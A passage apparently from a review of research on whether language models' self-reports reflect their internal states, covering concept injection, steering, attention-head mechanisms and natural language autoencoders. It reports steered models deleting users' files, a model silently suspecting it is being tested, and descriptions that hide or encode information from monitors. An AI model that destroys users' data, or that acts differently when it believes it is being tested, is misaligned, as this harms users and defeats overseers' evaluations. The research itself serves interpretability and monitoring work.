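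A transformer stores some of its results for each token so that attention can look them up later. The researchers used a concept vector to steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They removed the vector before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept, so any sign of the injection had to come from the results stored during that exchange.

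With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The team then added a document that explains how earlier activations can influence later tokens and summarises Lindsey's findings, and the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. A gardening text of similar length helped much less.

The researchers also looked for a "yes" before the last layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into probabilities to the activations of earlier layers. The probability of "yes" began to differ between injected and normal runs around layer 48 of 64. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability came close to 100% in injected runs, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in trials where their larger models answered "no". A denial is therefore weak evidence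 that a model has no information about the change.

The stored results also carried information about which concept it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts and measured, in bits, how much information its choices gave about the correct one. Perfect choices would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the document and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. Even with that best prompt, it recognised "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

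Lederman and Mahowald are not convinced that this is recognition. The stored results might keep pulling the model towards the topic of programming, which would make "programming" the item it is most likely to pick from any list. The controls also leave doubt about detection. Injections hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but the probabilities of those answers start near 0% or 100%, where a shift in log odds barely changes them. On questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions it rose more than on the injection question. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect, so the model does not respond to just any disturbance.

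The same prompt document that helped one model lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### A pain state that models do not report

Users and developers are more likely to care about states such as distress than about concepts such as bread, which are convenient for a test. Ferrara's November 2026 study injected a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing sentences about pain with similar sentences about fear, sadness and other sensations. The models almost never named the state, although a probe could identify it almost perfectly and extra training could teach them to name it.

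Ferrara compared each report with several controls:

- a sham run with no vector
- runs with random vectors, which he scaled to disturb the model's output as much as the pain vector did
- a text-only run, in which the model saw the answer it had written under the vector but the vector was gone

The text-only run shows how much the model could infer from its own words. The tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models covered 108 combinations of emotion, strength, wording and model. Only two trials, each from a different combination, had a correct report with the vector and an incorrect one from the text alone.

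These reports came after the vector had stopped acting on new tokens, so Ferrara also left it on during the question and answer. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At 2.5 times that strength, the Llama model named it in 37.8%. As a control, the same steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and it called that passage painful in 38.3% of trials. The vector had made the model more likely to name pain whether it was describing itself or the passage. Only one of the five model versions named pain significantly more often in itself than in the passage, by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.9). That version was a Qwen model with extra training to stop it denying that it has feelings.

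Fear showed up more clearly in the model's self-reports. With the fear vector, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of judgements about the neutral passage.

The pain vector did affect what the models chose to do. When Qwen2.5 32B was offered one button that deletes the user's photographs and another that turns on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials under the pain vector and in 29.2% under the sadness vector. Such effects may come partly from a preference for whichever button the prompt describes first. In a related task, the model could press a button that deleted the user's files or one that did nothing. Under the pain vector, it deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the delete button came first and in 9.4% when it came second. Without the vector, it never deleted them in either order.

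"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the vector produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" in up to 10 of 10 completions. No completion contained a word for physical pain. If the list of answers has no option for shame, a model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain". But this doesn't explain why the models nearly always answered that nothing had changed.

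Training a model to report some injected states did not teach it to name others. Ferrara trained a Qwen model to report six directions injected into its activations, including one for pain, and tested it on five others. The model named the new ones correctly in 0% to 6% of trials, and called sadness "pain" every time. It seems to have learned a label for each trained vector rather than a general way of reading its activations. The test can't rule out that the model read the new states correctly but had learned never to use their names.

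### Was it the activations or the prompt?

When a model detects an injection, its "yes" might mean "someone changed my activations" or only "something here is unusual". Lindsey's results can't show which one it means, because both statements are true in every trial with an injection and false in every trial without one.

Singh and colleagues separated them with a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but began the prompt with a long series of statements telling the model, for example, that it couldn't stop thinking about sushi. The text alone should make the model's state unusual. They first allowed only two answers, injection or no injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials that had one, 48.5% of the gaslight trials, and none of the normal trials.

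They then added a third answer, "prompt manipulation". The table shows the percentage of times Llama 3.1 70B gave each answer with one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After a real injection, the model cited the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. With the other wording, it mostly answered "injection" and did no better. Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports track irregularity in general, if they track anything.

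The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In the table, the model answers "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so it can partly distinguish them. The gaslight text is also visible to the model, which could identify those trials by reading, without any introspection. Llama did so only 27.7% of the time, so its errors may come partly from not understanding the task. Finally, the researchers injected at the layer where each model did best, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80, much earlier than Lindsey's best layer. A change that early resembles a change in the input and is perhaps the hardest kind to distinguish from one.

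### Would a simple alarm count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues don't think passing their test would show that a model introspects, because a simple threshold rule could also report injections correctly. Suppose the activations at some layer normally have a length of about 10, and an injected vector of length 20 is at right angles to them. The altered activation has a length of √(10² + 20²), or about 22. A rule that reports an alteration whenever the length exceeds 15 would be right every time and would meet the first three of Lindsey's criteria for introspection.

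Yet nothing in the rule seems to be about the model's state. Singh and colleagues compare the rule to the metal strip in a thermostat, which reliably bends as the room gets warmer. Calling the bending a representation of temperature adds nothing to the explanation of how the strip works, and they think the same is true of a detector that leads straight to a sentence about the self. Every layer of a transformer takes an internal state as input, so doing that doesn't make the detector special either.

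They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make metarepresentation more plausible. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use that state for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. Finally, the state should still track the abnormality when the usual cue is missing, for example when someone alters the activations without increasing their magnitude.

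Researchers have begun to look inside models for a mechanism that could decide between these accounts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and found features in the layers just after the injection that respond to a disturbance. Different features respond to different concepts. These early features suppress a second group in later layers, which by default makes the model answer "no". The model answers "yes" when the early features suppress the second group strongly enough.

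The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered along the difference between their vectors, first one way and then the other. The model detected both pushes in 23.3% of pairs. The mechanism is therefore not a single detector for one direction, which might respond to a push along that direction but couldn't also respond to the opposite push. Naming the concept relied mostly on separate components in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

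The default "no" seems to come from training. Macar and colleagues tested the model OLMo at successive stages of training. Before it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, it claimed to detect injections at least as often when there were none as when there were some. Afterwards it made almost no false claims and detected some of the real injections. Training can also make the "no" too strong. When the researchers removed from Gemma's activations the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. In Ferrara's study, by contrast, extra training against denying feelings did not lead the models to name pain.

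### Gates and routers

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the mechanism using a task that leaves less to interpretation. They gave a model ten numbered tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the number of the token where the concept was injected, or answer "none" if there was no injection. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

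Attention in each layer consists of several separate heads. The researchers recorded the output of every head in runs with and without an injection, and then swapped the outputs of selected heads between the two. They found two groups with different effects:

- **Gate heads**, 32 heads in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a position at all. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a normal one makes the model report positions, and the reverse swap makes it answer "none" more often.
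- **Router heads**, one or two heads in a later layer, influence which position it reports.

In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they produce for an injection at one token, such as token 3, and the router heads the outputs they produce for an injection at another, such as token 8. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. The router heads were not sufficient on their own, because the models often answered "none" when the researchers set the gate heads to their normal outputs, even though the router heads still had the location.

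Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of metarepresentation. They argue that if the injection translated directly into an answer, supplying the location should be enough to produce that answer. Instead, the model seems to process information about its state and then regulate whether to express that information. They also reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection, because noticing an internal anomaly could be the first step of introspection.

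One control bears directly on the threshold rule, because a rule based on length would respond as readily to a random vector as to a concept vector of the same length. The table shows how often the models answered when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order.

| Model | Concept vector: correct position | Random vector: correct position | Random vector: any position | No injection: any position |
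|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Random vectors caused no more reports than no injection at all, so the models can't be using the vector's length alone. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers tested each model on 100 of the 300 English words it located best and did not select the random vectors. Many ordinary words also work poorly, so the mechanism may be a set of detectors for particular directions, each with its own threshold.

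Having two stages doesn't rule this out either. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that controls the siren and another that shows which door is open. Disconnecting the first silences the alarm even if the second still identifies the right door, and nobody would say that the alarm represents its own states. Any task that allows "none" as an answer requires something similar. Singh and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence, and the study has begun to provide only one, by separating the injection from its length. Zou and colleagues leave for future work whether the same heads respond to other kinds of internal change, and they did not test whether the models use the signal for anything except the answer.

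### How natural is an injected state?

Lindsey warns that an injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in training or ordinary use, so the results may not carry over to natural states. Zou and colleagues injected vectors three to six times as long as the original activation, at one of the first four layers. A vector five times as long as the original activation and at right angles to it makes up 96% of the squared length of the result, leaving little of the original token. When the researchers instead replaced a token with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models picked out its position at most about 11% of the time, so in the injection trials they weren't simply reading a different word.

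A more basic difference is that natural states usually fit their context. Lindsey suggests that models may detect an injection because the activations don't fit the rest of the text. Such a mechanism would respond to sadness injected into a conversation about tax forms. It would probably miss the sadness that arises when a user describes a death in the family, because that sadness fits the text, yet this is the state a happiness rating is supposed to track. Success with injected concepts therefore doesn't show that a model can report ordinary states.

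Researchers could get closer to ordinary states by making smaller changes. With a happiness direction v of length one, they could take the happiness score s from one real conversation and give it to another:

h′ = h + (s − h · v) v

This changes the score from h · v to s and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The model reaches the new score in normal use, though that score may still be unusual for that conversation. If the ratings followed such changes but not equally large changes in other directions, they would depend on happiness within its natural range.

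## Can trained translators between activations and text check a self-report?

A probe measures one property that researchers chose in advance, but a self-report in words can be about anything, from boredom to worry about the user. Translating a whole activation into text, or a whole report into an activation, would help researchers check such a report. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do both.

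### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. The method uses three copies of one language model:

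- The **target** never changes. It reads text and supplies activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
- The **verbalizer** receives one activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, inside a prompt that asks for a description, and writes four or five snippets of text.
- The **reconstructor** reads only that description and outputs a guess at the original activation. It keeps the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a fitted linear map.

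In neuroscientists' terms, the verbalizer is a decoding model and the reconstructor is an encoding model. If z is the description of activation h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Untrained copies can't do the task. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking" there to predict the next words. For a text about Korean court politics in 1519, Claude's summary mentioned the formal chronicle style and the unfinished name "Annals of the Jos". The verbalizer learns to write such summaries from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training,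 the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would be perfect.

The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

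The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. Mentioning a mood also does little to reduce the loss. In the earlier invented example, the happiness direction accounted for 10 of the total variance of 4,009, so leaving happiness out of every description would lower the FVE by at most about 0.0025.

### Editing "rabbit" into "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions relate to what the target does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

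The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the target at the line break with the difference:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)
h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α is the size of the change relative to the length of h. At α = 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

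The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no number. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Editing the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steering with the difference, made odd answers much more common.

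Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a weaker reading, that steering with the difference may have the same effect as stating in the prompt that even numbers lose points. In that case the state affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is a belief, a memory of the instructions or just a tendency to give certain outputs.

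### Comparing descriptions with what the model says

Anthropic already compares descriptions of a model's activations with the model's own words in one case, to check whether the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations, the figure was under 1%. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards suspicion, and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic.

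One could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer for two reasons. When the model answers a follow-up question, it can use the whole conversation to work out something it hadn't noticed at the time, whereas the verbalizer receives only one activation. The model might also answer dishonestly.

The same comparison could test reports of mood, though this is a proposal and not an experiment that anyone has published. Researchers would:

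1. collect descriptions of activations at, say, 50 tokens of the reply before the rating question
2. have a judge estimate the model's mood from the descriptions, without seeing the conversation or the rating
3. compare the estimates with the model's ratings
4. repeat the comparison with descriptions from other conversations on the same topic

The last step shows how much agreement comes from the topic alone. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is practical to describe only a sample of the tokens in a long conversation.

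A description that doesn't mention a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favoured option D, and ran the same questions without hints to see which answers changed. A linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B's activations just before the answer could partly tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones (AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions, where guessing gives 0.5). None of the 465 descriptions of activations at that position mentioned a hint. With Gemma 3 12B, the probe did better, and again no description mentioned a hint.

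Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B about a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of each question, the model answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. So if a description and a self-report disagree, the description may be wrong, the report may be wrong, or the model may have a state that it can't put into words when asked.

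### A false description can still reconstruct well

If a verbalizer swapped "calm" and "uneasy" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would be unchanged, and so would the FVE. But a human reading the descriptions would mistake calm for unease and unease for calm. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent change in what the words mean.

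Anthropic's autoencoders show little sign of using a private code of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. But even without a code, a false description can still be useful to the reconstructor.

In an experiment that Denamganaï reviews, researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5 7B. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, the researchers told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false. Claude then judged how many claims in the finished descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text the target had read.

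| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After full training, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one. Training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less plausible. The second autoencoder probably reconstructed well partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else, and the snippet about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The false claims were also often close to the topic, so the reconstructor could learn which activations they tended to accompany.

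The researchers also added remarks unrelated to the text to the warm-start summaries. When every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer stopped writing that sentence within 100 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into each summary, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of them was about Carthage College.

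The two results are consistent. Descriptions have a length limit, so a remark that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, and training removes it. A false claim can survive training if it varies with the activation, because it then helps the reconstructor. This training would probably remove a stock phrase such as "the model is content" from every description, but it might keep a wrong word for a mood if the verbalizer used that word consistently.

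Anthropic's larger autoencoder does better, but it still makes many false claims. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. The autoencoder's FVE was 0.61, lower than either small Qwen autoencoder's, so a higher FVE doesn't mean truer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually at least related to the text, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking single claims. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes.

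All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Šekrst and Geld explain why claims about the model are harder to check. In their example, a description says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second part could be false without affecting the score. They suggest editing the second part and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

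When Bazzani and Mossing added a direct reward for true claims in the last 50 training steps, a larger share of the checkable claims were accurate, but artificially injected concepts appeared less often in the verbalizer's descriptions. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A verbalizer whose descriptions rarely contain false claims about the text may therefore be worse at detecting a state that the text doesn't explain.

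### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add things that the activation doesn't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; not the Li of the neurofeedback study) shows that these additions easily go unnoticed. It tests two earlier methods for describing activations. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes uses a verbalizer with no extra training. As a baseline, the study gives the same model the original text instead of the activations.

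The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%, but the text-only baseline also scored 64%. With a Ministral model, the baseline scored higher than both methods. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then taught the target model biographies of invented people, which the describing model didn't know. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the details matched what one would guess from a person's name. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to zero with made-up names and made-up answers, although the target had learned the facts. They also did the reverse and taught the biographies only to the describing model. When given activations from a target that knew none of the facts,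 it still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

A describing model could fill in moods in the same way. If an activation encodes that the user has lost a parent, the describing model may write "sadness" because it has learned how people react to death. The target might write "sad" in its self-report for the same reason. The two would agree because they are copies of one model with the same training, and their agreement would not be evidence that the target was in a sad state.

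In some results, verbalizers do recover information that isn't stated in the text. Researchers often test this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although a good guesser might work out the word from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Researchers could test moods in the same way, by having a verbalizer describe the difference between a model's activations on a happy and a neutral version of one conversation. The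 subtraction would cancel most of the shared content.

Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer any question about an activation, such as whether the model feels under pressure (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An oracle could therefore be asked about the state that a self-report describes, which a verbalizer might never mention. However, the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles gave confident but invented answers. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies vagueness as a problem, and warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text.

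Models trained to describe activations also do best on activations from their own kind of model. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model on Llama's activations, and it got no currencies right, compared with 79% for a Llama model. Some researchers see such gaps as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues disagree. They argue that a different model does worse because it first has to learn to translate the activations, while copies of one model already represent information in the same way.

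### Feeding the self-report to the reconstructor

The reconstructor allows a test that doesn't use the verbalizer's descriptions at all. It accepts any text, so researchers could give it the target's own self-report and see which activation comes out. This too is a proposal, and it would work like this:

1. Choose 100 conversations on one topic that differ in the state of interest.
2. Record an activation from each, at the layer the reconstructor was trained on, before any question about the state.
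3. In a discarded copy of each conversation, ask the model to describe its state in words.
4. Feed each report to the reconstructor, and measure the cosine between its output and all 100 recorded activations.
5. Count how often the closest activation belongs to the conversation that the report came from.

Guessing would match one report in 100 on average. Four or more correct matches would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the test could detect even a small success. To show that the match depends on the model's own report, researchers would repeat the test with an outsider's reports, such as those of a different model that reads the conversation and guesses how the first one feels. The self-reports would have to match better than the outsider's guesses.

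Self-reports don't resemble the text the reconstructor was trained on. Its training descriptions list a text's features in a clipped style and end with a comment on the last token, the part that matters most for reconstruction. A self-report such as "I feel fairly settled, though I'm unsure I'm helping" is in the first person and doesn't mention the last token. If the reconstructed activation doesn't match the original, the reason could just be that the reconstructor can't handle this kind of sentence.

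Several changes would reduce this mismatch. A separate model that sees only the report could rewrite it in the usual style, without adding anything about the conversation. Averaging the activations over many tokens would reduce the influence of the last token, and Bazzani and Mossing have trained autoencoders on averages of up to 256 tokens. Training the reconstructor on self-reports would also help, but the reports would have to come from other conversations, and the reconstructor might learn what the model usually says in each kind of conversation.

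Denamganaï has run a closely related test, using short accounts of conversations instead of self-reports. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the accounts from the transcripts, so they describe what was said and not the model's state. The easier version of the test compared the right account with accounts of other conversations. The harder version compared it with copies in which one or two claims had been made false, such as "reality-shifting adventure" changed to "time-traveling adventure". The table gives the share of false or unrelated accounts that scored below the right one, for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5 7B. The numbers in brackets come from repeating the test with evidence from the wrong conversation.

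| What the scorer used | Accounts of other conversations | Altered accounts | Altered accounts, right one reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor and activation | 0.80 | 0.54 (0.44) | 0.41 (0.40) |
| Language model reading the verbalizer's description | 0.86 | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.59 (0.53) |
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.97 | 1.00 (0.60) | 0.97 (0.58) |

The reconstructor usually matched an account to the right conversation, so it can make some use of text that no verbalizer wrote. But it barely distinguished true accounts from slightly false ones, and rewording removed that small advantage. Results with Gemma 3 12B were broadly similar. Using an activation oracle's answers in place of the descriptions didn't help.

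Even 0.80 is too low for the proposed test. If the right account scores higher than 80% of the other 99 on average, its average rank is about 21st out of 100. Those other accounts were also about different topics. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, found the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he used the system's own descriptions. Denamganaï quotes his view that this mostly confirms the round trip works.

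With current reconstructors, then, accurate reports of mood might well fail to match, so the test would need a positive control. Researchers could instruct the model to respond happily in half the conversations and sadly in the other half, write correct descriptions of both, and first check that the reconstructor can match those descriptions. If it can't, a failure with self-reports wouldn't show that the reports are inaccurate.

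A more sensitive version would borrow the method of the rhyme experiment. Take a report that says "settled", change that word to "uneasy", and subtract the two reconstructions:

d = R(settled) − R(uneasy)

The two texts are otherwise identical, so most of the topic cancels out. Researchers could then check whether h · d is higher in conversations where the model calls itself settled than where it calls itself uneasy. In effect, d is a probe built from words, and like any other probe, it would have to pass checks that don't use the reports, such as whether it separates conversations where the model is instructed to be calm from those where it is instructed to be uneasy.

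### Convincing pictures from meaningless data

Brain researchers have met the same problem when reconstructing images from brain activity. Several recent methods use fMRI scans to guide an image generator, which produces a photorealistic picture of what the person supposedly saw. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined such methods developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of scans. The methods performed poorly on a different dataset whose test images shared no categories with the training images.

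*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, reports that the decoder gets little more than a category from the scan, such as "airplane", and the generator supplies a typical airplane. As the output depends less on the brain data, it gets closer to that typical picture but looks just as realistic. According to the review, researchers have even obtained convincing images from randomised brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

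A verbalizer can go wrong in the same way, because its fluency comes from the language model, not the activation. The equivalent control is to give it an activation from an unrelated conversation and check whether its description of the mood seems just as convincing.

The choice of test matters as much as the control. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) estimates that in a sufficiently hard test, with 100 candidate images, a genuine reconstruction would identify the right image about 90% of the time and a spurious reconstruction about 1%. An easier test can hide this difference. Suppose the 100 candidates fall into ten categories of ten, and a decoder recovers only the category. If it chooses between the right image and one other picked at random, it succeeds about 95% of the time (94.5 out of 99), because it can rule out all 90 images from other categories and has a 50% chance against each of the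 nine from the same category. If it chooses from all 100 images, it succeeds only 10% of the time.

A self-report that mentions the conversation's topic but nothing true about the model's state would also score 95% and 10% if the 100 conversations covered ten topics. If all 100 were on one topic, it would score 50% and 1%.
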